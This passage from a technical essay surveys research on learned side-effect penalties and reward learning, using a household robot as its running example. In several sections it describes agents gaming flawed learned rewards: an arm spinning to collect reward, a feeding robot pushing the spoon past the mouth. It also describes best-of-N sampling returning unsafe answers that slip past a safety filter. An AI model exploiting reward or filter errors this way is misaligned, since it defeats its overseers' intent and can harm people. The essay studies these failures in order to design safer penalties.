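S is a table that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The agent reaches the object before time runs out with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

The simulation then adjusts w in small steps to make reaching the training goal more likely, with a term weighted by τ that favours some randomness. Each step is proportional to

(1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

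The first factor falls to zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal as a whole is valuable enough, whichever features supplied the value. The simulation of a second goal starts from the final values of w from the first. S, τ and the starting value of w contain 57 numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted a single set of these numbers, shared by all agents, to the observed choices.

We can use their fitted numbers to work through the red cross and the red diamond, starting w at zero for simplicity. Training on a red cross alone gives 67% of the goal's value to the cross shape and 33% to red. Training on a red diamond alone gives 56% to red and 44% to the diamond shape, in line with the real agents' preferences. If training on the red cross comes after training on the red diamond, the red cross starts with 42% of the value it needs, mostly because it is red. At the end of the second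 stage, red accounts for 75% of the red cross's value and the cross shape for 25%.

Brown and Young scored the method by how far its predicted choice probabilities were from the observed ones, with zero as a perfect match. The method scored 0.151, while assuming that all outcomes were equally likely scored 0.368. No method that adds up separate values for colour and shape could have scored below 0.125. A version that used only the last training stage scored 0.204, so the earlier stages mattered. The order of the stages mattered much less overall, since a version that ignored it scored 0.153.

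### Training with an object to ignore

Some of the mazes also contained a *distractor*, an object that had no effect on the reward. Going to it only wasted time, so these runs are the closest in the study to a lesson of the form "not this one". In the model, the direction of each training step becomes

(1 − P_g) · Sᵀφ_g − P_d · Sᵀφ_d

P_g and P_d are the probabilities of choosing the goal and the distractor, and φ_g and φ_d are their features. The second term lowers the value of whatever features the distractor has.

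Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red diamond. Partway through training, the agent chooses the goal 50% of the time, the distractor 40% and neither 10%. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect each other, the push is +0.5 on the cross shape, −0.4 on the diamond shape and +0.1 on red. Without the distractor, an agent that succeeded half the time would get equal pushes on red and the cross shape. A distractor that shares one feature with the goal therefore shifts learning towards the goal's other feature.

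Brown and Young fitted the model only to runs without distractors, then used it to predict the preferences of agents trained with distractors. The model scored 0.154, compared with 0.366 for equal guesses. This is good evidence that the same simple account applies to both kinds of training, at least in these mazes.

### When colour beats shape

An earlier maze experiment had the opposite result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting trials where the red line blocked the way.

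Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. In the original test, shrinking the images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem after the researchers corrected this. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line.

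The explanation is mostly in how a computer stores colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that uses the green channel can also detect a green line, but is less likely to respond to a red one. An apparent preference between colour and shape can therefore be a preference for one channel. This accounts for only part of the behaviour, since an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

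The channel an agent used could depend on the *random seed*, the number that determines its initial weights and its training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, changing only the seed. Only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed and used only one type of network. Their averages over many agents are therefore more reliable than any single case, and "shape beats colour" shouldn't be treated as a general rule. Someone building a penalty should train it with several seeds and compare the results on objects that have some of the features but not others.

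### From seeking to avoiding

These agents all learned what to seek, and none lost reward for touching a particular object, so the results are indirect evidence about side-effect penalties.

The classifier experiments are the closer match for a penalty network trained on an owner's labels. Cross-entropy loss treats the labels "objectionable" and "fine" symmetrically, so gradient starvation should affect a penalty network as much as any other classifier. It should also affect a reward network trained on human comparisons, which is usually trained with the same kind of loss. These predictions assume that the network has to extract the features itself, for example from images. If the designer supplies fragility and colour as two equally clear inputs, neither is easier to extract.

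The maze results would carry over more directly to an agent that learns to avoid things from its own penalties. But such an agent would face the apple-tasting problem, since it gets little further feedback about anything it avoids. Likewise, in the distractor formula, the push away from the distractor is proportional to P_d, so it disappears once the agent stops choosing the distractor. If the agent stops early, it may never learn which feature mattered. The maze agents also responded to objects, whereas an owner usually cares about an event, such as the robot breaking a vase, and may not mind the robot going near the vase.

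A direct test could use the same mazes. Agents would lose reward for touching a blue cross on the way to their goal. They would then choose between two equally long routes, one through a blue ring and the other through a red cross. Their choices would show whether they avoided the colour or the shape more strongly, and lengthening one route would measure the difference.

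## How a penalty that scores well in tests fails when an agent acts on it

Designers usually check a learned penalty on *held-out* examples, which they collect together with the training examples but don't train on. A penalty on blue things passes this check if the fragile things, and only those, are blue in all the examples. But the robot uses the penalty to search for the route with the highest total reward, and that search can lead it to situations that neither set of examples covered.

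### The brake light

*Causal confusion* means mistaking a feature that correlates with human judgments for one that causes them. The name comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which studies programs that learn by copying an expert's actions. In its main example, a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver's recorded actions by braking only when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network drives well if it learns from images with the dashboard covered.

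To test this, de Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action on the screen of the video game Pong. Networks trained on these images predicted held-out expert moves better than networks trained on the ordinary screen, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier driving results from Wang and colleagues, in which a network that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but covered little more than half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

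Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. They argue that the learner in these experiments could observe every relevant variable, so plain copying would work given unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough model. They attribute the failures to limited data or limited models, combined with feedback. For example, a car that brakes by mistake receives that braking as part of its next input and keeps braking. They accept the causal explanation when a cause is hidden from the learner.

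The dispute makes little difference to the household robot. Training rooms where the fragile objects are always the blue ones don't cover every situation, and the owner may react to something the robot can't observe, such as who owns the vase.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call this family of failures a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and note that nobody has shown that a fix for one case transfers to another. They also prove that more data can't help in one case, where a small network learns to correct a large, fixed one. The small network's training target is the human operator's action minus the large network's action. If the small network also receives the large network's action as an input, it can cancel that part of the target exactly, so its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch,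 however much data it has. Guo and colleagues avoid this by withholding that input.

### Causes and correlates of a person's choice

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the idea to rewards learned from human choices. Their causal graph can be written as

x, u → true reward → label ← η

Here x stands for the causal features that the program can observe, such as fragility, and u for those it can't, such as ownership. The label is the person's stated judgment, and η is the noise and bias in that judgment. The graph also has nuisance features, z, such as colour, which have no arrow to the reward. They can still correlate with x, either because both have a common cause (the household bought all its glassware from a blue range) or because of how someone collected the data. The program receives x, z and the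 labels, but not the arrows.

The labels in this kind of learning are comparisons. A person looks at two *trajectories*, τ_A and τ_B, each a sequence of states and actions, and says which is better. The usual way to fit a reward to such choices is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(τ_B preferred to τ_A) = exp(r(τ_B)) / [exp(r(τ_A)) + exp(r(τ_B))]

r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If two routes are equally long and one includes a penalty of −2, the model predicts that the person will choose the other route 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

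Test accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred trajectory has the higher learned total. It ignores the size of the margin, but a planner needs the penalty's size to weigh it against a detour. The size of reward differences also affects training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracies, two reward models with those accuracies can differ greatly in how quickly they improve an agent's true reward. The slower model gives the agent's early outputs rewards that are too similar.

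### High accuracy, low success

Tien and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. A program generated the labels from a known true reward, so no people took part. The trajectories came from a trained agent that acted at random between 0% and 100% of the time. Pairing each of 324 trajectories with every other gave 52,326 comparisons for training, and 60 other trajectories gave 1,770 for testing. New agents then trained for a million steps on the learned reward.

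| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These are averages over three random seeds. Poor optimization of the learned reward does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the failing agent totalled 45.0 on the learned reward and −42.7 on the true reward, while the agent trained on the true reward totalled 3.4 and −5.6. The learned reward would therefore have given an agent an incentive to abandon the good behaviour even if it had found it.

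In Feeding, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have depended on the distance between them. Suppose the spoon is at −10 cm when it is well in front of the face, −2 cm when it is close and 0 at the mouth. A reward that rises with position ranks these three correctly, but it also ranks +5 cm, past the mouth, above 0. Few if any training trajectories went behind the person's head, so the comparisons rarely exposed the mistake, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. A penalty for coming close to a vase could fail in the same way if the robot had approached vases only from the left in training.

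The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, fast-moving joints were associated with slightly higher reward, and the learned reward rose slightly with speed. As an invented example, suppose each unit of speed adds 0.1 and speeds in training stay below 5. Speed then adds less than 0.5 per step, which would rarely change the outcome of a comparison. An agent that reaches a speed of 200 collects 20 per step. The learned reward had correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below a successful reach, but none of the training comparisons covered an arm that was both folded and spinning very fast.

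More data of the same kind helped unevenly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching only from 0% to 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward got worse. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The reward learned from the smallest dataset favoured a poor policy, but the one learned from the largest correctly favoured the good policy. Tien and colleagues think this happened because the true reward is simple. It depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly as an input.

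### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

Reacher's true reward depends only on how far the arm's tip is from the target and how much force the joints use. The reward network also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Test accuracy also rose slightly when they were removed, so the comparisons contained some evidence against the distractors. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, because the main error involved the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

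Tien and colleagues also simulated four imperfect users. One made random errors, mostly on close calls, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Another gave slightly less weight to the early part of a trajectory, a third skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high with all four, but the agents' performance dropped sharply. The first user mislabelled less than 3% of the comparisons, and test accuracy was no lower than with error-free labels, yet the agents did far worse. Reward networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation data (another held-out set) could also lead to worse behaviour than networks trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

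The robot did worst when the reward network couldn't observe a cause of the reward. In Feeding, when the network couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the network could observe the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could do the task without this information, but the network needed it to learn what the person wanted. Similarly, a robot that can't tell who owns a vase could avoid guests' belongings if someone gave it the right penalty for each object, but it couldn't learn that penalty from the owner's reactions alone. It would probably rely on colour or location instead.

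The reward network received all the measurements needed to identify a successful scratch, which required contact at the right place, movement since the last contact and limited force. But it learned the task well only when Tien and colleagues added a single input marking a successful scratch. Making the network larger didn't reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward better than the smaller one in the training situations but worse in the situations the agent visited later.

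### One hundred shortcuts

Suppose a robot can choose among 100 harmful shortcuts, all quicker than the safe route, and each independently has a 1% chance of going unpenalized. In a test on randomly chosen shortcuts, the penalty would be 99% accurate on average. But the chance that at least one shortcut goes unpenalized is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a planner that compares every route will find such a shortcut and take it because it is quicker than the safe route. With 500 shortcuts, the chance that at least one goes unpenalized is over 99%.

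Errors caused by a spurious feature are not independent, however. A penalty on blue misses every route through clear glass. If a penalty has an average error rate of 1% over 100 shortcuts, the chance that it misses at least one is only 1% if it misses either all of them or none, but 100% if it always misses exactly one. The risk from a penalty on blue depends mostly on how often the robot works in a house where clear glass stands in its way.

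*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses the same effect in systems that sample N answers from a language model. These systems discard the answers that a learned safety filter rejects, then return the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. If each sample has a 1% chance of being an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outscores every acceptable safe answer, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time when N is 100, and at least 99% when N is 500. Wachi and colleagues also construct cases in which the average errors of the filter and the reward are arbitrarily small, yet a large enough N makes an unsafe choice almost certain.

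A system can limit the damage from a flawed filter by staying close to random sampling among the answers that pass it. Suppose 1% of those answers are unsafe. If the final choice departs from random sampling by a χ² divergence of at most 1, the risk of choosing an unsafe answer is at most about 11%, however many samples the system draws. This limit doesn't fix the filter, so even purely random sampling leaves a 1% risk. The theory assumes independent samples, so it fits a robot that picks from a set of randomly generated routes better than one that plans move by move.

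Tien and colleagues tried a related remedy, training a second network to recognize behaviour unlike the training data and subtracting reward when the agent behaved that way. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent exploited the second network's errors as well. Regularly adding comparisons that included the agent's latest behaviour didn't remove the problem either.

### Errors in the agent's favour

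An agent avoids states where the penalty is too large, so those errors can go unnoticed. But it has a reason to enter states where the penalty is too small if doing so helps with its task. The penalty will therefore be too small in a disproportionate number of the states it visits, even if the two kinds of error are equally common in the test set.

A penalty is safer than a learned task reward in one respect. The Reacher agent could keep collecting reward by spinning, so the error effectively gave it a new goal. A penalty that can't rise above zero gives the agent no reward to collect. If the penalty doesn't cover breaking the glass bowl, the robot will break the bowl when it is on the shortest route, but has no reason to seek it out when it is in a corner. This protection disappears if the designer lets the network output any number, because the network might then assign a positive reward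 to something unfamiliar.

False penalties can also make missed penalties more harmful. Suppose the safe route passes a blue plastic cup and the shorter route runs through the clear bowl. A penalty on blue lowers the safe route's score but not the harmful one's, so the robot may choose the harmful route even when it saves very little time.

*Constrained reinforcement learning*, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit, provides some evidence that agents favour underestimated costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains how choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates leads to underestimation. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and each is independently estimated at 4 or 6 with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average.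 The lower of the two estimates is 4 three times out of four, so an agent that picks the action with the lower estimate acts on an estimate that averages 4.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost exactly 4.

Gao and colleagues measured this in two standard methods by comparing the estimated costs with averages over 1,000 runs, and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had earlier reported severe underestimation in another method, which also kept to its cost limit poorly. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the environment supplied the correct cost at every step, and the agent had to learn only the future total. A learned penalty can also be wrong at each step, so these experiments are indirect evidence about learned penalties and may understate the problem.

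Increasing the penalty's weight does not help when the penalty fails to detect a side effect. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows this with a safe action, whose reward and cost are both 0, and an unsafe action, whose reward and cost are both 1. A cost model trained without examples of the unsafe event predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The agent then values the unsafe action at 1 − β·0 = 1, whatever the weight β. In the combined objective for the household robot, doubling θ2 would leave the penalty for breaking the clear bowl at zero and double the false penalty for touching the blue cup.

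### Later tests with known spurious features

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious features. The reward network learned *offline*, from comparisons among recordings made in advance. In three tasks, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled when the agent moved and settled when it stopped. In recordings where the agent walked to the goal and stopped there, still water predicted success, so the network could learn to reward stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal's position or colour was misleading, and the usual arrangement appeared in 90% of training levels.

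Over five seeds, the standard method often but not always learned the spurious goal, so a designer who trained only one reward network could have been lucky and seen no problem. In a task where the agent had to cross a row of lava, the standard method's average return was 8.70 (standard deviation 12.83). A method that chose which recordings to compare and sorted them into a single ranking averaged 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97), though Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong.

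The closest match to the blue vase is an experiment in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user always preferred that a robot handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube had the same colour throughout training, and the researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry reward networks, some trained on images and others on lists of numbers that included each cube's size and colour.

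| Task | Images, original colours | Images, swapped | Listed features, original colours | Listed features, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83.3% | 16.7% | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 100% | 86.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a network that scored 5.3% chose by colour almost every time. Accuracy dropped less with listed features, which is consistent with networks favouring whatever is easiest to extract, since colour is easier to see in an image than relative size. The image networks also had half as many comparisons and longer stretches of behaviour to judge, so the format may not explain the whole difference. When a network learned two tasks together from listed features, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised its accuracy on the swapped "pick up" task only from 57.3% to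 69.3%.

Location can mislead a learner, as colour can. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), people's objections were about a laptop that stood near a cup. Every model trained on corrections to a robot arm's movements learned to respond to the area where the two objects had first stood, rather than to the laptop itself.

Perfect correlations like the one between size and colour are unusual outside experiments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, varied the correlation between two qualities of chatbot answers, truthfulness and following instructions. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on similar test data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On test data where the two qualities tended to go in opposite directions, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Because every combination could still occur in training,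 Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a shortage of informative examples and not as non-identifiability. Enough data would solve the problem, but few owners will provide that much. If one fragile object in 100 isn't blue, there is an 82% chance that 20 reprimands for breaking random fragile objects will all be about blue ones.

High test accuracy is therefore weak evidence when the test examples share the training correlations, but it can be useful when they don't. In a separate set of simulated manipulation tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.924 between a reward's accuracy outside its training distribution and the success of agents trained with that reward. This suggests testing the household penalty on clear bowls and blue plastic cups, even if the training rooms contain neither.

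## Choosing the features a penalty may depend on

The designer's choice of inputs limits what a penalty can learn from the owner's feedback. Without information about colour, it can't learn to avoid blue things, but without information about ownership, it also can't learn to protect guests' belongings. Research on side effects includes two opposite approaches to choosing inputs. One gives every object its own feature, and the other describes every situation with a few shared properties.

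### One feature for each object

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building. The features include whether each carpet is clean, where each box is, and whether each door is open. The robot may change *free* features, such as its own location, but must never change *locked* ones. It treats *unknown* features as locked until the user gives permission to change them. Unlike a penalty, this prohibition can't be traded against a longer route, but the designer still has to choose which features it depends on.

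Zhang and colleagues assume that the answers are independent, so the robot learns nothing about one carpet from permission to dirty another. In the household example, it would learn nothing about the clear glass bowl from an objection about the blue vase. The robot would still protect the bowl, because nobody has said that breaking it is fine, and it would protect a second rubber ball for the same reason. Colour can't mislead this robot because none of its features describe colour. But the robot can't generalize from one object to another, so a house with 100 objects may require 100 answers. If every object has a feature and the answers are correct, the robot's only errors will be false penalties. An object without a feature has no protection.

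The robot avoids tedious questions by first working out which unknown features could affect its choice of route. In one example, the quickest route crosses a carpet. Three slower routes go through a closed door, and two of these also require moving a box. Another box and another door are not on any of these routes, so the robot never asks about them.

If the robot can ask only one question, covering k features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*:

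MR(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the question, q′ is any other question of the same size, c is the set of features the user would let the robot change, and u is the value of the best permitted route after the answer. Suppose the robot already has a permitted route of 12 moves, which crossing a carpet would shorten to five and moving a box would shorten to seven. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed it to move the box, which leaves its route five moves longer than necessary. If it asks about the box, the worst case leaves its route seven moves longer than necessary, so it should ask about the carpet.

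Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on 6-by-6 grids with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found a question with the smallest maximum regret in every case they checked against exhaustive search. A greedy method often did as well when the question covered few features, but did worse than their algorithm as the number of features grew.

This method improves on a permitted route that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If we think of the features as carpets, one of the paper's examples has two routes that cross a shared carpet, and each route also crosses a carpet of its own. The user allows the robot to dirty the shared carpet with probability 0.5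 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared carpet first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with one of the others, because a refusal for the shared carpet rules out both routes.

The 2018 paper also mentions a way to relax independence. If the designer knows that all boxes have the same answer, the robot needs to ask about only one. This saves questions, but it brings back the problem of spurious features. If the designer groups objects by colour instead of fragility, the blue vase will be grouped with the blue plastic cup rather than the glass bowl. A robot that asks about only one object in each group won't find out that the grouping was wrong.

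### A few features for every situation

In Anand and Saisubramanian's vase experiment, the two inputs, vase and carpet, occur in only three combinations: hard floor without a vase, hard floor with a vase, and carpet with a vase. The robot therefore applies what it learns about breaking one vase on a hard floor to every other vase on a hard floor.

Suppose that every vase the robot broke in training stood by a window. A classifier that received the robot's coordinates could learn to avoid the window instead of vases. Anand and Saisubramanian's classifier couldn't make this mistake because the designers had already removed position from its inputs, not because the feedback ruled it out. Removing position helps when it is irrelevant, but it would also prevent the robot from learning that an owner doesn't want it in the nursery.

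Saisubramanian and colleagues also left out location in their 2022 experiments, then tested the effect of leaving out features that mattered. In one task, a robot pushed a box across a room and could dirty a rug. The penalty normally depended on whether the robot was pushing the box and on the surface type, but in a second version the learner did not receive the surface type. In a driving task, where the car could splash pedestrians, they removed the features for puddles and pedestrians and left only the car's speed. The agents became worse at avoiding side effects in both tasks.

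Suppose one push in five is over a rug and has a penalty of 10, and the others have none. A learner that minimizes squared error without the surface as a feature will predict the average, 2, for every push. A route's predicted penalty then depends only on its number of pushes, so the robot has no reason to go round the rug. More feedback will make the estimate of 2 more precise, but the learner still won't distinguish pushes over the rug from the others.

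### Choosing where to ask and how

Anand and Saisubramanian's main contribution is a method for choosing which states to ask a person about when the number of questions is limited. It looks for *critical states*, where feedback should improve the classifier most. The method first groups states with similar features and divides the questions equally among the groups. After each round, it compares the person's answers with the classifier's earlier predictions and allocates more questions to the groups where they differ most. It always samples at least one state from each group.

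The program also chooses the format of the feedback. It can ask the person to approve actions, correct the robot, pick the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. In one test it could also use recordings of where a person looked. It chooses based on how informative each format has been, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to respond. It gives a bonus to formats it has rarely used, so that it keeps trying them.

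The feedback format affects the size of the penalty. A plain "no" doesn't indicate severity, so the program treats every disapproved action as severe. Breaking a vase on carpet then gets a penalty of 10, when it would get 5 if the person could label it as mild. As a result, the robot will take longer detours than the objection justifies.

In four simulated tasks, the adaptive method matched or outperformed the alternatives at reducing side effects. Among single formats, corrections needed the least feedback but required constant supervision. In a navigation task where some damage was unavoidable, the average cost of a trip was 36.1 for an agent with no learned penalty, 49.2 for the adaptive method and 51.4 for an agent that knew the true penalties. The adaptive method's average is imprecise, with a standard error of 13.7.

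The method groups states by the same features that the classifier uses. In the vase task, these features leave out colour and ownership, so nothing in the method makes it ask about both blue and clear vases, and comparing groups can't show that colour or ownership matters. Even with better questions, the classifier couldn't use a feature that is missing from its input.

### Teaching the robot a missing feature

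The designer can instead start with a few features and let people add others. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this for a robot arm carrying a cup. When a person pushes the arm away from a laptop, the program estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the program prompts the person to teach it a new feature.

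The person does this with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to the laptop, they place the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. A neural network learns a value for each state, on the assumption that the value falls along the trace. Training uses the Bradley-Terry model again, but compares the feature values of earlier and later states instead of the rewards of two trajectories. It also encourages the starting values to be similar across traces, and the ending values likewise. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the robot experiments, provides 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces provide 7,410, which is why a few movements can be enough to train a network. The program then uses the original push to work out how much weight to give the new feature.

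In three tasks, Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations. The rewards learned through traces were closer to the true rewards at every amount of data. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to those taught by experts than to untrained ones. But the researchers had told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify the feature behind their own objections. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people teach each feature separately, then demonstrate how to combine them.

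Traces work best for features that change gradually as the robot moves. Fragility and ownership don't change like this, so the owner of the blue vase would need another way to teach them.

Even a taught feature can depend on the wrong inputs. The fullest description of the arm and its surroundings contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often learned spurious correlations among them. Bobu and colleagues reduced the description to 36 numbers, 27 for positions and nine for the orientation of the robot's hand. Training on all 36 still caused problems for some features, so in their main results they used either positions or orientation. They also tried choosing between the two automatically, by training on half the traces and testing on the other half. This method picked the right set about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the learned feature worse.

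Reducing the inputs further could also help. One feature penalized moving the hand over or between two objects. The network learned only the feature's general shape from all 27 position inputs, but it also learned the finer detail when given just the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects.

### Asking a language model for features

A language model can suggest features without being taught them. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method in which GPT-4o compares a person's demonstration with the route the robot would currently choose. GPT-4o names one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute it. Inverse reinforcement learning then fits weights to the enlarged set of features, and the robot plans a new route. This repeats until the route is close enough to the demonstration.

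The table shows results from simulated tasks in which the relevant object had moved since training. A score of 1 matches the best route under the true reward, and 0 matches the worst.

| What the robot had to avoid | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Reward learned from raw state | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Lava | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
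| Laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

Rewards learned from the raw state were often no better than choosing a route at random. Asking the language model for all the features at once worked better, but Peng and colleagues found that prompting alone tended to produce many irrelevant ones. In tests with a real robot in a cluttered room, one method that relied on prompting alone included the robot's position relative to every object as features. ALGAE adds features only when the current ones fail, which helps keep the list short.

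These results come from five test scenes and three random seeds per task. ALGAE also decided when to stop by comparing routes on the true features, which a household robot wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the route instead.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, use a similar idea to train robots by imitation, without learning a reward or penalty. In one experiment, a person guided a robot straight across a room when a shirt was on the floor, but around a drill when there was one. The instruction to throw away a can didn't explain the difference. In such cases, GPT-4 receives a list of the objects in each scene, suggests preferences that might explain the change, such as avoiding electronics, and gives each a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot can ask the person. The language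 model then selects the objects that matter, and the robot learns from a version of the scene that contains only those.

The robot learned to go round a laptop after training on examples of avoiding only a drill. A side-effect penalty needs this kind of generalization, but the test wouldn't have caught a wrong guess such as "avoid hard objects", because a laptop is hard too. In nine simulated scenarios, the method tended to do better than the alternatives, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. In a study with 12 people, robots that could ask about personal preferences did better than robots that relied on the language model's best guess.

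Both methods rely on the language model's common sense about which features matter. This resembles Goodman's preference for entrenched words and has the same limitation. A language model would probably guess that an owner who objects to a broken vase cares about fragility, and it would be wrong if the owner were instead worried about guests' belongings.

### Leaving features out and letting them in

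More feedback can't make a penalty depend on a relevant feature that the designer left out, but it can reveal that something is missing. Suppose the owner minds only when the robot breaks guests' vases, and the penalty's only inputs are whether a vase is present and the type of floor. A guest's vase and any other vase on the same floor will then have identical descriptions, but the owner will object only to breaking the guest's. If the owner is consistent, this conflict proves that the inputs are incomplete.

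An irrelevant feature doesn't cause such conflicts, so the mistake of including one can go unnoticed until the robot encounters something like the clear bowl. Extra features also increase the number of rules that fit the answers. They can do harm even when the data contain some evidence against them, as the distractors did in Tien and colleagues' Reacher task.

This is a reason to start with a short list and add features when the answers conflict. But the list may be incomplete even if the answers don't conflict. If the penalty receives colour but not fragility, and everything fragile in training is blue, the answers won't conflict and the penalty will rely on colour. The designer should therefore include common reasons for objecting, such as fragility and ownership, even if the first few answers don't seem to require them.

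Coordinates need particular care. If every object stands in a different place, a flexible enough learner can use position to fit any set of answers about those objects. The answers will then never conflict, even if the feature the owner cares about is missing.

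## Writing penalties over objects and relations

Zhang and colleagues' robot needs a separate answer for every carpet, while Anand and Saisubramanian's classifier describes a whole situation with two features. A designer can also keep the objects separate and judge them all by the same standard. An *object-centric representation* describes a scene as a set of objects, each with its own attributes, rather than as one image or one long list of numbers. The penalty can then cover every object in the room, including objects nobody has mentioned to the robot.

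### One function for every object

The program starts by listing the objects in the scene. For each object i, it records the attributes xᵢ, such as material and colour, and what the robot's action did to the object, eᵢ, such as "moved" or "broke". It then applies one function, c, to every object and adds up the results:

R_N(s,a) = c(x₁,e₁) + c(x₂,e₂) + … + c(xₙ,eₙ)

A new object adds a term to the sum but no new numbers to learn, and the order of the objects makes no difference.

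The alternative is to learn one weight per named object. After the owner's two reactions, the weight for knocking over the vase is −10 and the weight for the ball is 0. Neither reaction involves the glass bowl, so a learner that starts the bowl's weight at zero will leave it there, and the robot will drive through the bowl. If the learner instead uses a function shared across objects and has learned a weight of −10 for breaking any fragile object, the bowl also gets −10, and the robot will take a detour of up to nine moves to avoid it.

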